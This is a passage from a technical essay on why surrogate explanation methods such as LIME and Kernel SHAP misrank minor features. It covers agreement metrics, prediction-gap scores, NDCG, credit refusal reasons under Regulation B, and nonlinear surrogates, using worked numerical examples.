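Only median income, which is first, has the same rank in both columns. Both rankings can still be correct, because the SHAP importance is the average size of a feature's effect, regardless of direction, while the coefficient is the slope of the best straight line. Kim and colleagues prove that the two can differ by any amount. If the output depends on the square of a feature whose values are symmetric around zero, the feature can have the largest SHAP importance and a coefficient of exactly zero, because the rise at one end cancels the fall at the other. Their surrogate covers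 the whole dataset, but a local surrogate fitted to widely spread samples can have the same problem.

To test for a mismatch, the analyst recomputes the reference, using contributions measured against the same background for Kernel SHAP on a linear model, or differences in average output between bins for LIME with its default bins. For example, the model with weights of 10 for A, 1 for B, 0.8 for C and 0.6 for D might receive an input that is 1.0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5 above the background averages. The contributions are then 10, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, so the minor features are in the opposite order from their weights. A perfect Kernel SHAP explanation would have a feature agreement of 0.50 at k = 2 against the weights, but 1 at every k against the contributions.

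Sampling noise is easier to check. The analyst reruns the surrogate with several seeds and compares the runs with one another. If the runs agree with each other better than with the reference, noise can't be the main cause of the low agreement. The analyst can also use several times as many samples. If agreement doesn't improve at all, the cause is probably something else.

To find out whether near-ties are responsible, the analyst can measure how much importance the surrogate's choices hold:

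captured importance = (reference importance of the surrogate's top k) / (reference importance of the reference's top k)

Both sums should exclude the dominant feature, because it would outweigh the other features. The rejected applicant's ranking and the six-feature example both have a feature agreement of 1/3 at k = 3, but this score differs between them.

| Example | Minor features in the reference's top 3 | Minor features in the surrogate's top 3 | Captured importance | Average for a random order |
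|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | Debt 0.40, years in job 0.35 | Savings 0.31, credit lines 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Six features | B 0.08, C 0.07 | E 0.03, F 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The applicant's surrogate picked features that are somewhat weaker than the right ones. In the six-feature example, B is four times as important as F, so near-ties can't explain the disagreement. If A were included, captured importance would be 0.87 and the problem would be easy to miss.

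All of these tests take the reference as given. The remaining one goes back to the model, so it can also show that the reference is at fault. In the six-feature example, the reference puts B and C in the top three and the surrogate puts E and F there. Suppose each importance is the amount the output falls when that feature goes to a baseline value, and that the effects add up. The two lists then make different predictions:

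| Features set to baseline | Fall predicted by the reference | Fall predicted by the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| E and F | 0.05 | 0.13 |

Running the model on the original input and the two changed ones shows which list is closer. Freedman and Toni similarly removed disputed attributes from a problem and asked the language model to choose again.

The analyst should also change each feature alone. If the separate effects don't add up to the joint effect, the features interact, and each one's importance depends on how the method divides the shared effect. The size of the change also matters, because a small change measures sensitivity while replacing the value with one from the background data measures contribution. Choosing the wrong one brings back the mismatch that the first test was meant to remove.

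### Scores that miss the problem

Many studies have no reference ranking and report other scores instead. One of these is cosine similarity, which multiplies the two lists of importances feature by feature, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two lists as vectors. For the six-feature example this is

0.3586 / (0.6124 × 0.5909) = 0.99

Feature A accounts for 0.348 of the 0.3586, or 97%. Without A, the similarity falls to 0.77, below the average of 0.83 expected if the same five coefficients were in random order.

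Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use the average cosine similarity between repeated explanations of the same input to check whether the relative order of the features stays the same. But two runs that produced the two columns of the six-feature example would score 0.99, even though every feature except A changed rank. When one feature dominates, a stability score close to 1 is therefore weak evidence about the order of the minor features.

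R² has a similar weakness, because minor features may account for only 2% of the variance. Correlated features add another, which Kim and colleagues demonstrate with a model that adds two features. A linear surrogate can fit this model perfectly, with coefficients of 1 and 1. But if the features have a correlation of ρ, equal and opposite errors in their estimated covariances with the output are multiplied by 1/(1 − ρ) in the coefficients. At a correlation of 0.95, errors of +0.01 and −0.01 become +0.20 and −0.20, so the surrogate's coefficients are 1.20 and 0.80 even though its R² is still 0.999.

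Their results on real data also show that a surrogate with a better fit can have less stable coefficients. On California Housing, the surrogate had an average R² of 0.78, but its coefficients moved by about 65% of their overall size when the researchers resampled the data. On a concrete strength dataset, R² was only 0.60, but the coefficients moved by 12%. In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) recommend checking surrogates for engineering simulators for consistent explanations as well as accurate predictions, because several surrogates can be equally accurate and still rely on different internal logic.

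Prediction-gap scores seem more promising because they use the model itself. Agarwal and colleagues define two of them:

gap on important features = average |output for the input − output after adding noise to the top k features|

gap on unimportant features = average |output for the input − output after adding noise to all the other features|

For these scores they used 100 noisy copies of each input, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 on features scaled from 0 to 1, and averaged the results over k. A good ranking should have a high gap on important features and a low gap on unimportant ones. These are the results for the logistic regression on HELOC, the home-equity credit dataset:

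| Method | Rank agreement | Gap on important features | Gap on unimportant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.076 | 0.073 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.029 | 0.046 | 0.096 |
| SHAP | 0.029 | 0.045 | 0.096 |
| Random | 0.046 | 0.039 | 0.098 |

LIME matches the exact gradients on both gaps, although it puts many features in the wrong position. The reason is that the gap at a given k depends only on which features are in the top-k set. For a linear model with normally distributed noise, it is proportional to

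√(sum of squared weights of the features that receive noise)

Swapping two features of nearly equal weight hardly changes this sum at any k. LIME had a feature agreement of 0.910 on HELOC, so most of the features it picked were correct. The equal gaps therefore suggest that LIME mainly confused features with similar coefficients, a much milder fault than one would infer from its rank agreement of 0.682.

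A dominant feature can keep the same score from revealing a worse fault. If the importances in the six-feature example are the weights of a linear model, the square root for the top three features is 0.609 with the reference ranking and 0.601 with the surrogate's. These differ by just over 1% because the dominant feature, A, is in both sets. The gap on unimportant features shows the fault more clearly. Its square root is 0.062 for the reference and 0.117, nearly twice as large, for the surrogate, because the surrogate left B and C outside its top three. An analyst who suspects that minor features are misranked should check this gap, and look at the results for individual values of k before averaging them.

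On the Adult Income data, LIME scored better than the exact gradients, with 0.126 against 0.124 on important features and 0.063 against 0.065 on unimportant ones. Yet its ranking was less accurate, since its rank agreement with the coefficients was only 0.875. A likely reason is that the dataset mixes numeric and yes/no features. The benchmark can't add a little noise to a yes/no feature, so it flips the value about 8% of the time, which produces the same average change as the noise on a numeric feature. But the averages differ when the benchmark perturbs several features at once. Noise on two numeric features with a weight of 1 moves a linear output by 0.11 on average, while flipping two such yes/no features at that rate moves it by 0.15. A ranking that puts yes/no features a little too high therefore gets a better score.

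Adding equal noise to every feature measures sensitivity, which is why SHAP's gaps on HELOC are close to random and its rank agreement is low.

### When the lower ranks matter

There is a reasonable case for ignoring the lower ranks. If swapping two features barely changes the output, a reader who wants to know what drove the prediction loses little from the swap. The rejected applicant's income lowered her score by 2.40 points, six times as much as her debts did, and both rankings place income above debts. A longer list is also harder to read, and each extra feature is less likely to be ranked reliably.

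Minor features can matter a lot together. Agarwal and colleagues' logistic regression on the Framingham Heart Study data has 15 features. Under the exact ranking, noise on the top k features moved the model's output by an average of 0.042, while noise on the rest moved it by 0.074. These averages must leave out the larger values of k, because averaged over every k, an exact ranking would score at least as high on the top features as on the rest. If they cover only k up to a quarter of the features, as the agreement scores appear to, the rest always included at least 11 features. None of these matters much alone, but an explanation that stops at the top few leaves out more than half of what the model responds to.

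Credit decisions are the clearest case where a reader needs several top-ranked features. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit to be specific and to include the principal ones, so naming only the dominant feature may not be enough. The rule doesn't set a number, but according to its official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

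Only features that counted against the applicant can be reasons for refusing her. Taking those from the table in the first section gives two lists:

| Reason | By reference importance | By surrogate coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income (−2.40) | Income (−2.10) |
| 2 | Existing debt (−0.40) | Savings (−0.38) |
| 3 | Savings (−0.31) | Open credit lines (−0.33) |
| 4 | Open credit lines (−0.22) | Existing debt (−0.30) |

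A letter with four reasons would name the same features whichever list the lender used. A letter with three reasons from the surrogate's list would leave out her debts, the second most important reason. The effect of a ranking error on the applicant therefore depends on how many reasons the lender gives.

The commentary also shows that there may be more than one acceptable reference. A lender may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who scored at or just above the pass mark. Suppose applicants in the second group earn $38,000 on average. Against that background, the woman's income of $30,000 contributes 0.04 × (30 − 38) = −0.32 points, and if the group's debts are typical, her debts become the leading reason at −0.40. A surrogate that disagrees with the list of reasons from one background might agree with the list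 from the other.

A small weight can also matter because of what the feature is. Suppose the lender's model subtracts 0.10 points from the score of everyone in a protected group. That would be the smallest importance in the applicant's table, so an auditor who read only the top five features would miss it. If 50,000 people from the group apply and 2% of them would otherwise pass by less than 0.10 points, the penalty causes 1,000 refusals.

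Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that explanations that misstate the importance of attributes such as race or gender could lead users to believe an unfair model is fair. The quality of explanations may also differ between groups. In the Adult Income data, the gap on unimportant features differed most noticeably between men and women for Gradient × Input and SHAP. An auditor worried about one attribute shouldn't rely on its rank. It is safer to change the attribute, run the model again and count how many decisions flip, though this won't detect other features that stand in for it.

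### Weighting the score by importance

If small swaps don't matter, the score can give them less weight. The usual choice is normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which comes from research on search engines. It adds up the reference importances in the order the surrogate ranks them, with a discount for lower positions:

DCG = sum over positions i = 1 to k of [reference importance of the feature at position i / log₂(i + 1)]

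NDCG = DCG of the surrogate's order / DCG of the reference's order

A perfect order has an NDCG of 1. In the six-feature example, swapping only B and C gives 0.998 at k = 6, while swapping B and F gives 0.977. The larger mistake lowers the score more, a difference that rank agreement can't measure.

The dominant feature causes trouble here as well:

| Order of the minor features | NDCG with A first | NDCG without A |
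|---|---|---|
| Reference order | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random, on average | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| The surrogate's order | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Reversed | 0.97 | 0.74 |

With A in the calculation, even the worst order of the other features scores an NDCG of 0.97, and a random order averages above 0.98. The score is useful for minor features only if the analyst removes the dominant one and reports the average for a random order alongside the result. Because NDCG depends on the sizes of the reference importances as well as their order, those sizes must be reliable.

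### Choosing k for each input

Another option is to set k separately for each input, so that it covers only the important features. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) compared a fixed k of 4 with their rule for text, which selects local peaks in importance above the sentence average. For pairs of methods that included Gradient × Input or Integrated Gradients, the rule raised agreement by at most 0.02, on a scale where two methods with nothing in common score 0.50.

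Grouping words into phrases helped more. Kamp and colleagues found that two methods often select different words from the same phrase. In two-word phrases such as "the ships", Vanilla Gradient nearly always selected the noun, while Gradient × Input selected "the" about half the time. When they counted a phrase as selected if any of its words was, average agreement between methods rose from 0.61 to 0.69, while the random baseline rose only from 0.54 to 0.57. Some of the disagreement was therefore over which word to select within the same piece of evidence. The same could happen in a table with columns for both salary and income tax, so grouping closely related columns before ranking them would be a sensible check.

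With phrases, the rule for k also brought larger gains over a fixed k, up to 0.07. But part of that gain came from selecting more phrases, an average of 6.9 instead of 3.7 for Integrated Gradients, and larger sets overlap more easily. Kamp and colleagues checked this by shuffling each method's scores. On single tokens, Integrated Gradients agreed with its own shuffled scores at 0.60 and with the other methods at only 0.58 to 0.59. When the rule used the average of the positive scores instead of the sentence average, k fell to between 3.3 and 4.6 tokens, and every method's agreement with the others was higher than its shuffled baseline.

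For tables, an analyst could stop at the last rank that a significance test confirms. This keeps ranks that may reflect only sampling noise out of the score, but it doesn't improve the explanation. It also doesn't help a lender who has to name four reasons when the test confirms only two.

### Adding features to the surrogate

The obvious response to a surrogate that leaves out minor features is to let it use more features. Kim and colleagues tried this on seven regression datasets, building their surrogate from the top three, five or seven features by SHAP importance. They explained a random forest each time and averaged the results over 20 random data splits.

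R² usually rose with k, and the largest gain was often between three and five features. On four of the datasets, three features captured little of the forest's behavior. But the extra coefficients weren't always easy to interpret. On the bike-sharing and concrete datasets, a better fit came with more features whose sign was unclear or with coefficients that varied more under resampling. On California Housing, however, the coefficients became steadier as k grew.

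On the Air Quality data, going from three features to five raised R² only from 0.955 to 0.958. But the share of features with a clear sign, meaning a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, fell from 93% to 71%. That is an average of about 0.2 unclear features out of three and 1.45 out of five, so more than one of the two extra features was, in effect, unclear. The longer list fits only slightly better, and the features at the bottom are less reliable.

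The intervals don't account for first choosing features by their SHAP values, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Because the surrogate is global, the experiment gives only indirect evidence about LIME or Kernel SHAP. Still, the results suggest that an analyst who raises the limit on features should report each coefficient's error along with the overall R².

### Nonlinear surrogates

A linear surrogate can't follow a curve, so some researchers replace it. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) introduces HF-LIME, which uses multivariate adaptive regression splines. These build a curve from hinge functions such as max(0, debt − 50), which is flat up to a debt of 50 and then rises in a straight line. HF-LIME also draws its samples directly from the neighbourhood of the input.

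Shrestha and colleagues compared HF-LIME with LIME and with LEMON, which uses the same kind of sampling as HF-LIME but fits a linear surrogate. They used five datasets, three kinds of classifier and six bandwidths, and measured the error on 50,000 new samples near each input. HF-LIME's error was 64.8% lower than LIME's on average, and LEMON's was 47.0% lower. Most of the improvement therefore came from better sampling. HF-LIME's hinges cut the remaining error by 32%.

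The results cover only error, so they don't establish whether the minor features were in a better order. There is good reason to think the order might have been better. In the four-feature model with a jump in A, a nonlinear surrogate that reduced the standard deviation of the residuals from 5 to 1 would cut the chance of swapping B and C from 26% to less than 0.1% with the same 500 samples.

A curve has no single coefficient to rank, so Shrestha and colleagues take the coefficient of each hinge as its contribution and combine the hinges that use the same feature. Suppose the surrogate includes 0.05 × max(0, debt − 50) and the applicant's debt is 20. The hinge is flat there, so a small change in her debt has no effect, but debt still receives an importance of 0.05. This could introduce a new ranking error even when the surrogate fits well.

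Bouyahia and Kalogeratos use a neural decision tree as the surrogate. It starts as an ordinary tree, then softens its splits so that training can adjust them all together. They report that it is consistently more faithful than LIME's usual surrogates. Their three measures are R², the cosine similarity between repeated explanations, and the cosine similarity between explanations of neighbouring inputs. An ordinary tree can reach a high R² while splitting only on the dominant feature, and none of these measures would reliably show whether the neural tree does the same.

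### Training models so that explanations agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues change the model itself. They train it to predict accurately, with an added penalty when two explanation methods disagree about the same input. This raised agreement on new data in all three of their datasets, and it also raised agreement between methods that weren't part of the training objective. The penalty trades off against accuracy, so the developer has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

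Part of the benefit may be real. Explanation methods tend to agree more on models that are close to linear, and a model with fewer curves and interactions is easier to explain correctly. But the training produces a different model, so it can't help anyone explain decisions an existing model has already made.

Training a model to make two explanation methods agree also weakens their agreement as evidence. Kamp and colleagues argue that when two methods work in different ways and reach the same result, the result is more likely to be right, much as a scientific finding is more credible after an independent replication. They make this argument cautiously, because some methods agree by design. After such training, the methods' agreement is no longer independent. Both could give the same wrong order, and the penalty for disagreement would be just as low as if both were right. To check the order,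 the developer would still have to change the minor features and see how far the output moves.
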